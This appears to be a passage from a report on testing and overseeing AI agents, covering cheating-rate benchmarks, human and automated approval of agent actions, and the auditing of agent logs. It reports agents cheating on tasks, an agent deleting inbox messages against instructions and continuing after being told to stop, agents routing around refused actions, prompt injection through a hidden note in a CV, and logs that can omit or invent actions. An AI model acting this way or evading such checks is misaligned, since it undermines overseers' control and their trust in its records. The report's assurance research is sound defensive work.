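The pilot study produced 1,800 scenarios for financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. The ontology-based scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, while the usual method, which combines invented types of customer with types of situation, covered 33.1%. Tuan and Sanyal found the same difference when they repeated the study with three families of language models.

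These results support only a modest claim. More than half of the requirements still had no test. The advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ontology may add little. Coverage measures whether a scenario tests a rule, not whether an agent obeys it. A language model did the scoring, and Tuan and Sanyal have not yet compared its judgements with those of human experts.

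Tuan and Sanyal also describe a Vietnamese bank that tested an agent for screening new customers. The bank ran it in "shadow mode", where it worked on real cases but its decisions had no effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then showed that the cause was a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode avoids much of the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the cases are real. It works well for screening and ranking, but less well for an agent whose next step depends on the result of a payment it hasn't made.

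Standard tests are also useful for comparing models. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Among the 20 models, the rates included:

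| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is wide enough to remain even if the tests contained substantial errors, and it gives a buyer a sound reason to prefer one model to another. The three Google results also suggest that a certificate for one model shouldn't cover others from the same developer.

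The low rates call for more caution. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Running each variant five times makes the results more precise for those 25 scenarios, but not for any others. The tracker compares models, so a shop that adds its own tools and instructions to GPT-6.2 Astra can't assume that its agent will cheat in 0.8% of cases.

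Limiting an agent's authority makes advance tests more informative. With the refund agent's three tools, six steps allow 3⁶, or 729, sequences instead of a million. With a cap on each action, testers can also calculate a maximum loss from the failure rate. If 1% of 10,000 refunds go wrong and the average order costs £38, the shop loses about £3,800, which it may well accept. A payments agent with the same failure rate and a £5,000 limit on each payment could lose £500,000 over 10,000 payments. For ordinary mistakes, 300 representative tests might therefore be enough for the refund agent but far too few for the payments agent. These loss estimates don't account for an attacker who finds a failure and repeats it, so the payments agent also needs its daily limit.

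### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could test the value of advance assessment by comparing agents' test results with their performance in real use. Before release, the assessor would calculate a 95% upper limit on each agent's failure rate, including agents that did badly in the tests. Researchers would then count each agent's tasks and failures in real use. If the tests are representative, no more than about five agents in 100 should exceed their limits. If 30 did, certificates based on those tests would deserve little trust.

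The records would need to separate attacks from ordinary use and date every change to the model, its tools or its memory, so that researchers could see how long a test result remains valid. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. That comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so an employer that uses a recruitment agent with its own tools and data would need separate figures. The records would also miss failures that nobody noticed, so to find unfair rankings, people would have to reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's scores.

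## Whether human approval prevents harm

A person can check an agent's actions before they take effect, even if tests can't establish everything it will do. The six cyber agencies, Singapore's IMDA and the first stage of Utah's prescribing pilot rely on such checks, and Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Approval prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises a harmful request and refuses it. Recent studies have measured how often reviewers do so, and most of the results are poor.

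### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

"Human oversight" can mean three different arrangements. A company could use any of them for an agent that pays invoices:

| Arrangement | Example | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A clerk approves every payment before the bank receives it | Any harmful payment the clerk recognises, even an irreversible one | Harm that arises only from several payments together, if the clerk sees them one at a time |
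| Supervision with power to interrupt | A clerk watches the payments and can halt the agent | Harm that builds up, such as the last 90 of 100 duplicate payments | The first few payments, or anything faster than the clerk |
| Review afterwards | A clerk checks a sample the next day | Repetition of a mistake, and losses the company can still recover | Irreversible harm from the first mistake |

Stopping an agent also requires a control outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking, and continued when told to stop. A switch that revoked its access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletions regardless of what the model did.

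As users of coding agents gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that figure passed 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users therefore do step in, but these figures don't show whether they do so at the right moments.

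### How often people catch a harmful request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if that share were harmless.

Planting a harmful request gives a better test. Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

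Two smaller studies found more refusals. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each and varied how much information the approval screen showed.

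| Study and approval screen | Reviewers | Share of requests that were harmful or out of scope | Share of those that reviewers approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary request | 1,053 | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, description of each action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | About 8 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | Half | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
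| Hossain and colleagues, preview of the consequence | 20 | Half | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers did worst where harmful requests were rarest, and such requests are also rare in most real work. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause. Anthropic's testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Yan's figure includes some fairly innocent overreach, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%.

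Approval is even less reliable when the reviewer depends on the agent for information. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and discount contrary evidence. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists received simulated AI advice on mammograms. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

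*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, judging by a randomised trial reported in NEJM Clinician of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

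Expert review works in some settings. In the trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They usually identified these when they worked with the system, and they made fewer errors overall with its help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. A finance clerk who knows the suppliers is therefore a better reviewer than whoever happens to be using the agent, if the clerk has enough time.

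### A thousand requests a day

Suppose the payments agent makes 1,000 requests a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each:

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes

That is more than a full working day of unbroken attention. The clerk could finish sooner by working at the pace of Yan's participants, but they let through a good deal. If the company asks for approval only when a payment is irreversible or unusually large, and 40 of the 1,000 qualify, the load changes completely:

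| Requests that need approval | Time on each | Attention per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| All 1,000 | 8 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 40 large or irreversible ones | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 40 large or irreversible ones | 3 minutes | 2 hours |

The last row leaves time to open the invoice and compare the bank details with the supplier's file.

The shorter list could also catch more. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive over several months, 80 of them large or irreversible. At the refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment, a clerk who reviews everything would stop about 6, because nearly all the harmful requests would come after the fiftieth request of the day. A clerk who reviews only the 40 large or irreversible requests each day would stop about 14, which is still poor, and nobody would review the other 20 harmful requests. A fixed daily limit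 would have to contain those, especially as an agent can split one large payment into several small ones that escape review.

### Better requests, second reviewers and delays

Supporters of human approval argue that most of these failures come from badly designed approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Dayos divided its IT requests similarly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a related design in simulation, and the agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. It also found that making fewer requests helps only if the important ones remain.

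Yan's study supports that warning. Some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the approval requests they received from 18 to about 11. But they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they received. Having just written rules, they may have assumed that anything still reaching them was probably acceptable, though the study can't confirm this.

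The content of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

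Hossain and colleagues tested approval requests that preview an action's consequences. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An attacker's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are approved. The preview adds that the attached report was built from raw rows.

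Reviewers approved 55.0% of harmful requests when given a bare description, 43.3% when given the exact details of the action, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps and 24.2% with the preview. Most of the improvement thus came from showing the evidence at all, and the difference between the log and the preview could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The preview was no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

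A preview for the payments agent might show that £4,800 will go to an account added yesterday and that the bank can't reverse the transfer. Practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise support showing whether an action is recoverable. As with LeanGuard, the facts must come from the company's own records, not the agent. The approval must cover only the payment on the screen, and a click alone does not count as an authorisation grant.

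The effort required to refuse also affects whether people approve an action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. A company encourages approval if it requires one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the harmful requests, only a quarter get past both. At the 86.4% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, about 75% would still get past both, for twice the labour. Two clerks who read the same misleading preview are likely to make the same mistake. It would be better for one clerk to compare the invoice with the order and the other to phone the supplier to confirm the bank details.

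Delays give people time to stop some actions that can't be reversed once taken. If the bank holds large payments for four hours, a supplier has time to report that its details are wrong, or an alert can reach a clerk. The bank, not the agent, must enforce the delay. The delay helps only if somebody investigates during those hours, and it doesn't suit urgent work.

People may also review plans more carefully than individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read and evaluate plans. A plan also makes it easier to notice when several small actions would together do something forbidden.

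### Automated reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given much of this work to a separate AI model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. At the same ratio, the clerk's 1,000 requests would fall to about four.

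Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company's human testers saw, and fatigue did not affect it. But those commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

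An independent test was much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the actions of three coding agents and the responses of their automated reviewers. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Stronger models did not reliably lower these rates.

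The main cause was missing information. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the reviewer let it delete a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the recorded actions, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so real users would probably state the scope less exactly.

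This suggests dividing the work. The user knows whose files the agent may delete or which suppliers it may pay, and can state this before the task begins. Fixed rules can then enforce precise limits, such as a maximum payment, while an automated reviewer judges requests that no rule settles. People would handle the few requests that are large, irreversible or uncertain.

The evidence for replacing human approval of routine coding actions with automated review is already fairly strong, because people review these actions so badly. It is weaker for payments or medical decisions, which are unlike either company's tests. Automated review also creates a new risk: if the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request, no person sees it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system doesn't guarantee security and may not catch a model that deliberately makes a harmful request look benign. Somebody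 should therefore recheck a random sample of its approvals.

### What a regulator could measure

A company can satisfy a rule that requires human approval by hiring a clerk to click a button. A regulator that wants the approval to work could require results instead:

| Measurement | How the company would obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | Plant harmless imitations at random times, including late in a shift | The rate falls as the shift goes on |
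| Legitimate requests refused | Have an expert recheck a sample of refusals | The reviewer refuses almost everything |
| Time per decision | Compare it with the amount of evidence on the screen | Approvals come faster than anyone could read |
| Correct judgements reversed | Record the reviewer's view before and after showing the agent's recommendation | Wrong advice often changes a correct view |
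| Time to stop the agent | Run unannounced drills | The agent completes more actions after the order to stop |
| Time to discover a mistake | Trace errors found in later review | The money is usually gone by then |
| Harmful actions nobody reviewed | Recheck a sample of automatic approvals | Serious cases appear in the sample |

The measure of reversed judgements comes from medical research, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes it as a way to quantify automation bias. It suits the recruitment agent because a recruiter can assess a few applicants before seeing the ranking.

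Planted harmful requests would provide the most direct evidence of whether reviewers stop real ones. They must look real to the reviewer but have no effect if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment. They should include subtle cases, such as a changed bank account on an otherwise normal invoice, because a reviewer who catches only absurd requests offers little protection. They may also keep reviewers alert by making harmful requests less rare.

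Planting more requests also gives a more precise estimate of the refusal rate. A clerk who refuses ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of such requests, at 95% confidence. If a team refuses 90 out of 100, its true refusal rate is probably between 83% and 94%. A regulator could set a minimum rate for each kind of harm and, when a team falls below it, require the company to give each reviewer fewer requests or reduce the agent's authority.

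## Which records can settle a claim about an agent

Planted requests measure how well a company's reviewers work, but not what its agent did with real requests. Certificates, proofs and limits on authority also depend on records at some point, because somebody has to establish which actions the agent took and who permitted them. Zhao and colleagues adapt a method from professional assurance work for deciding whether the available records can establish this. In that work, an auditor checks before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

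### Fixing the claim first

Before anyone reads a record, the company and the auditor agree on the four parts of an auditable claim: the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise, a company that has already seen its logs can pick the month or the rule that suits it.

A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a permission, the records can establish it only if the log that should contain the item is complete for the relevant time. The claim is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records captured every action, and each action complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the record that would have settled it.

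Before there were AI agents, *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) already used this kind of verdict. It classed statements about a log as true, false or unknown, because real logs are often incomplete.

### One claim, five states of evidence

In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's agent reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but doesn't specify a policy version, period or record. The auditor therefore rewrites the statement as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve an authorisation grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

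There are three logs with three writers. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external email it delivers. The case then changes the evidence that the auditor has:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address | The March claim is undecidable |
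| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment; a user approved at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered at 10:02:15 | This email complies |
| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address; the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the complete grant log contains no grant | This email breaks the policy, and the March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
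| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the gateway delivered four; the server has no grant for the fourth | The fourth email is undecidable |

The email in state B complies, but it is weak support for the claim about March, which depends on every other email that month too. In state D, the missing grant may have existed, so the auditor would be wrong to report a breach of P-7. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it didn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The auditor could tell which of these happened if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

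### Why a click does not prove permission

The confirmation in state C shows only that the agent's own interface logged an event under somebody's account. It doesn't prove that the user approved the action, because a faulty or compromised agent could log a click that nobody made, or show the user one recipient and then email another.

Kasselman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in the June 2026 version of the IETF draft on agent authorisation. They state that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and that the software must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. However, the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not its arguments. A log entry showing that the server allowed the agent to send an email could meet that minimum without settling a claim under P-7, which depends on the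 recipient.

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way to tie approval to the details of a transaction. When an agent asks a payment service to send £5,000 to Example Ltd, the service writes and signs a description of that payment, which the agent must pass on unchanged. The approver therefore sees what the payment service will do, and the resulting token covers only that payment. In the draft's example, the approval request expires after five minutes.

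### Three conditions, and the reasoning behind them

Financial auditors test separately whether recorded transactions took place and whether the books contain every transaction. Agents make both tests harder because an agent often writes the only record of its actions, including its own approvals. Zhao and colleagues argue that supporting a claim about an agent therefore requires an independent record that covers the relevant actions, permission tied to each action's arguments, and a test for completeness that is separate from the test for tampering.

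The proofs that support is impossible without these conditions all use one idea. Suppose the refund agent's log lists two refunds in March, both within policy. Those may have been the only two, or the agent may also have refunded £900 on a £38 kettle without logging it. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the £900 refund happened and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

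- **Coverage.** If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can ever return "supported".
- **Permission.** If the independent records don't show that a person approved this recipient or this amount, they fit a history in which nobody did. A policy that requires such approval then can't receive a verdict of "supported".
- **Completeness.** An action that the agent never logged changes neither the signatures on its log nor the links between entries. The log passes every check for tampering whether or not the action happened.

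Disproving a claim about an agent takes far fewer records than confirming it. A single £900 refund in the payment company's log is enough, even if other records are missing. If the breach is that the agent acted without a grant of permission, the auditor also needs a complete log of grants to show that none was given.

The proofs assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. They also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that nobody under audit can change those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. In practice, people share passwords and gateways have faults. Without these assumptions, an agent's own log would still not be enough, because there would be more possible histories that the auditor couldn't rule out. Claims would also be harder to contradict.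 If an agent's software can invent entries, an entry in the agent's log no longer establishes that the action took place, and the auditor needs the gateway's record as well.

The conditions are also necessary without being sufficient. A mail gateway gives full coverage only if the agent can't send email by another route.

### What hash chains and signatures can reveal

A hash chain, like the one in Sharif's log format, reveals later changes to an entry, and a copy of the latest hash kept outside the system reveals a rewrite of the whole chain. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an auditor can check which key signed an entry and whether the entry has changed since.

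Both techniques protect only entries that exist. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to refund $450 and does so. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries, leaving a shorter chain in which every link is still correct.

Shaw reproduced this by setting a database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashing the database. In five runs it lost seven decisions that the client had already received, and the chain verified every time. When the database saved each entry before confirming it, no decision that a client had received was lost in 70 runs, covering normal operation and 13 kinds of fault. Shaw built both the system and the test and ran everything on one laptop, so the result without losses needs repeating elsewhere. The losses are convincing by themselves, because one example is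 enough to show that a valid chain can be incomplete.

Agent software can also write a false record from the start. A coding agent's harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls and logs them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a separate log of the traffic between harness and model exposed all 28 falsehoods.

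| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone reveals it? | Chain plus an outside copy of the latest hash? | Independent record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone later changes an amount | Yes, unless they recalculate the later hashes | Yes, if the copy covers that entry | Yes |
| The newest entries disappear | No | Yes, if the copy covers them | Yes |
| The agent never logs a refund | No | No | Yes |
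| The agent logs a refund that never happened | No | No | Yes |

An agent's records can omit events even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its system "guarantees integrity of recorded events, not that all events reach the recorder".

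Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of a separate log. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered records. The AI model that flagged records most often caught 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. On a later set of records, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, an automatic comparison with the separate log found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so longer-running agents may produce differences that these rules don't cover.

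### Auditing the refund agent

The shop claims that every refund its agent issued from 1 to 31 March met version 3 of the refund policy. Under version 3, the refunds on an order cannot total more than the price paid. Suppose version 3 also requires a supervisor to approve a grant naming the order and the amount before the agent issues any refund above £200.

| Log | Who writes it | What the auditor takes from it |
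|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent's software | The refunds that the agent recorded, with order numbers and amounts |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | Who approved what, up to which amount, and when |
| Payment log | The payment company | What each customer paid, every refund, and the credential behind it |

The payment log is the independent record. It also contains the original prices, because the payment company also took the customers' payments. The auditor should get the log directly from that company, since an export prepared by the shop would come from the party under audit.

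1. **Check that the logs are complete.** The payment and grant logs should cover all 31 days without gaps. The month's refunds should also add up to the amount that left the shop's bank account.
2. **Look for other routes.** If the agent can also issue store credit, the payment log doesn't cover everything it can give away.
3. **Match the agent log with the payment log in both directions,** using a shared identifier, the order number and the amount.
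4. **Add up the refunds on each order,** including any from before March, and compare the total with the price paid.
5. **Find a grant for every refund above £200.** It must cover that order and amount, and it must have been valid and unused when the payment went through.
6. **Give the verdict,** and list every missing record beside it.

The auditor can match the records by computer and doesn't need to sample. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 refunds would not settle a claim about every refund.

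Unless the table says otherwise, only the agent uses the credential in these examples:

| What the auditor finds | This refund | The March claim |
|---|---|---|
| £38 refund on a £38 order, in both logs | Complies | Supported only if all the others comply too |
| £45 refund on a £38 order | Breaks the policy | Contradicted |
| £250 refund with a click in the agent's interface, but no grant in a complete grant log | Breaks the policy | Contradicted |
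| The same £250 refund, but the grant log for that day is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable, unless another refund contradicts it |
| £250 refund without a grant, through a credential that staff also use | Undecidable | Undecidable until the shop can show who issued it |
| £20 refund on a £60 order, missing from the agent log | Complies | Unaffected, but the agent log is incomplete |
| Refund in the agent log, but not in the payment log | The payment company paid nothing | Undecidable until the auditor has ruled out other routes, such as store credit |

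Matching entries don't always establish that permission came first. If the grant log gives 10:02:11 and the payment log 10:02:15, a five-second clock error could reverse the order. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another IETF draft, suggests putting an unpredictable single-use code in each permission. If the payment company can't pay without the code and copies it into its own record, the payment must have come after the decision. The code also needs an expiry time, or an old permission would pass the same test.

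The enforcement point's log of allowed requests can't replace the payment log, because it records decisions, not payments. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of decisions reached the client more than two seconds after the request. By then the client software would have stopped waiting and, in its strict setting, refused the action, so the enforcement point's log would list an approved refund that nobody received.

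Zhao and colleagues have not tested how often auditors reach the right verdict with their method. They suggest testing this by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields and entries, and scoring the auditors' answers. The verdicts also don't reflect the scale of the violations. One £250 refund without a grant contradicts the March claim as fully as 300 would, so a useful report would also give the number and value of the exceptions.

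An "undecidable" verdict can also reward bad record-keeping. A shop that loses its grant log gets a better result than one whose log shows an unapproved refund. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. A contract or regulation could remove this incentive by making the loss of a required log a separate breach, while leaving the verdict on the refund "undecidable".

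### What independent records cost

Storage and speed are small problems for an agent like the shop's. The separate log in the study by Dai and colleagues needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, or 2.78 times as the researchers stored it, with every rewrite of a file kept. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record. Shaw's laptop handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, so a thousand refunds would take about 17 seconds.

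Log failures are more disruptive when a system cannot act without a record, because it has to stop when its log stops. In most of Shaw's tests, such a system rejected nearly every request while the fault lasted. A shop may accept a short halt in refunds, but a hospital might prefer that an urgent action go ahead with a marker showing that no decision was on record. Shaw's system offers both settings and is permissive by default, so a company that wants the stricter guarantee has to choose it.

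Independent records also spread personal data. A full record of the refund agent's work contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a second organisation may hold a copy. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifier linking records across companies can also reveal which services a person uses. They propose storing a hash of a conversation in the shared log and keeping the text elsewhere, although even the hash reveals that an exchange took place at a certain time.

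A log can be protected against changes and still allow personal data to be erased. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) encrypts the personal details and erases only those when the retention period ends. The hashes don't depend on the encrypted text, so the chain still verifies, and the log still shows that each decision was made and what its outcome was. An auditor checking a claim that depends on the personal details must finish before they are erased. Zhao and colleagues propose that independent records keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the refund claim, those are order numbers, prices, amounts, times, credentials and grants, so the customer's complaint can be left out.

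Unmonitored routes are the hardest problem. An agent that can run code might send email through an outside web service, bypassing the company's gateway. Dai and colleagues closed off such routes in 84 runs by confining the agent to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. This is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, but much harder for an office agent that needs dozens of online services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion between the operator, agent and service.

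### What stays out of reach

Some policies can't be checked from records like these. Whether an email complies with a rule to disclose "no identifying information" depends on what its words mean to someone who knows the people involved, which a log doesn't record. The refund logs also can't establish whether the kettle was cracked. A verdict under a company's own policy doesn't decide whether the company broke the law or who must pay for the damage. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, requires an explicit statement of what a record does not establish, which would help readers who mistake a clean audit for a general endorsement.

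Records also can't show what an approver understood. In state B, the server recorded that a user approved the right recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery. The same three entries would appear whether the user had read the document carefully beforehand or clicked without looking. To find out whether approvals involve any judgement, a company has to test its reviewers with planted requests.

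## Whether a verified rule makes an agent safe

Planted requests can expose a reviewer who approves without looking, but they can't expose a payment that never reaches the reviewer. Suppose a customer who paid £300 for an order asks the shop's agent for a full refund. The agent proposes a refund of £150, then another of £150. The policy enforcement point allows both because neither is above £200 and the total doesn't exceed the price paid. Both proofs hold, but the shop has refunded £300 without the human approval that Rule B was meant to ensure.

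The proofs are correct, but the shop wrote a rule about large single refunds when it wanted a person to review large payouts. This difference between a formal specification and what people wanted is called the specification gap, and it is the strongest objection to relying on formal assurance.

### Repairing the refund rule

The shop can apply the £200 threshold to the order's total instead of to each refund. With T as the total refunded so far, x as the proposed refund and G as a person's grant for it:

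Repaired Rule B: T + x ≤ 200, or G is true

The first £150 refund still goes through because the total refunded on the order stays below £200. The second would bring that total to £300, so the check blocks it until a person approves it. Any refund that leaves the total above £200 now needs approval, however the agent divides the money.

A customer with five orders of £200 each could still get £1,000 back without approval. The shop could add a daily limit for each customer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a similar limit for an agent that sends emails and transfers money. The check adds up each recipient's transfers for the day and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. But a customer who opens five accounts counts as five recipients, and any further rule would likewise close only the loopholes that somebody has thought of.

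A check of this kind can't enforce every precise rule. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the check can't determine whether the confirmation will come, and it can't reverse the payment afterwards.

### Three kinds of requirement

Suppose the agent refunds £38 for the cracked kettle, then tells the customer by email that accepting the money ends their right to complain. The recipient, the order and the amount are all correct. No simple rule about the tool call's arguments would catch the harm, because it lies in what the email means. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

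The shop's requirements fall into three groups, according to what somebody would need in order to check them:

| What settles the requirement | Examples for the refund agent | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call's arguments and stored data | Refunds never exceed the price paid; emails go only to the customer's own address | A proof about the check |
| Judgement about meaning | The email isn't misleading; the agent offers compensation only to customers who ask for it | Tests, and review by a person or another model |
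| Facts the system can't see | The kettle was cracked; the person writing is the account's owner | Inspection, photographs or identity checks |

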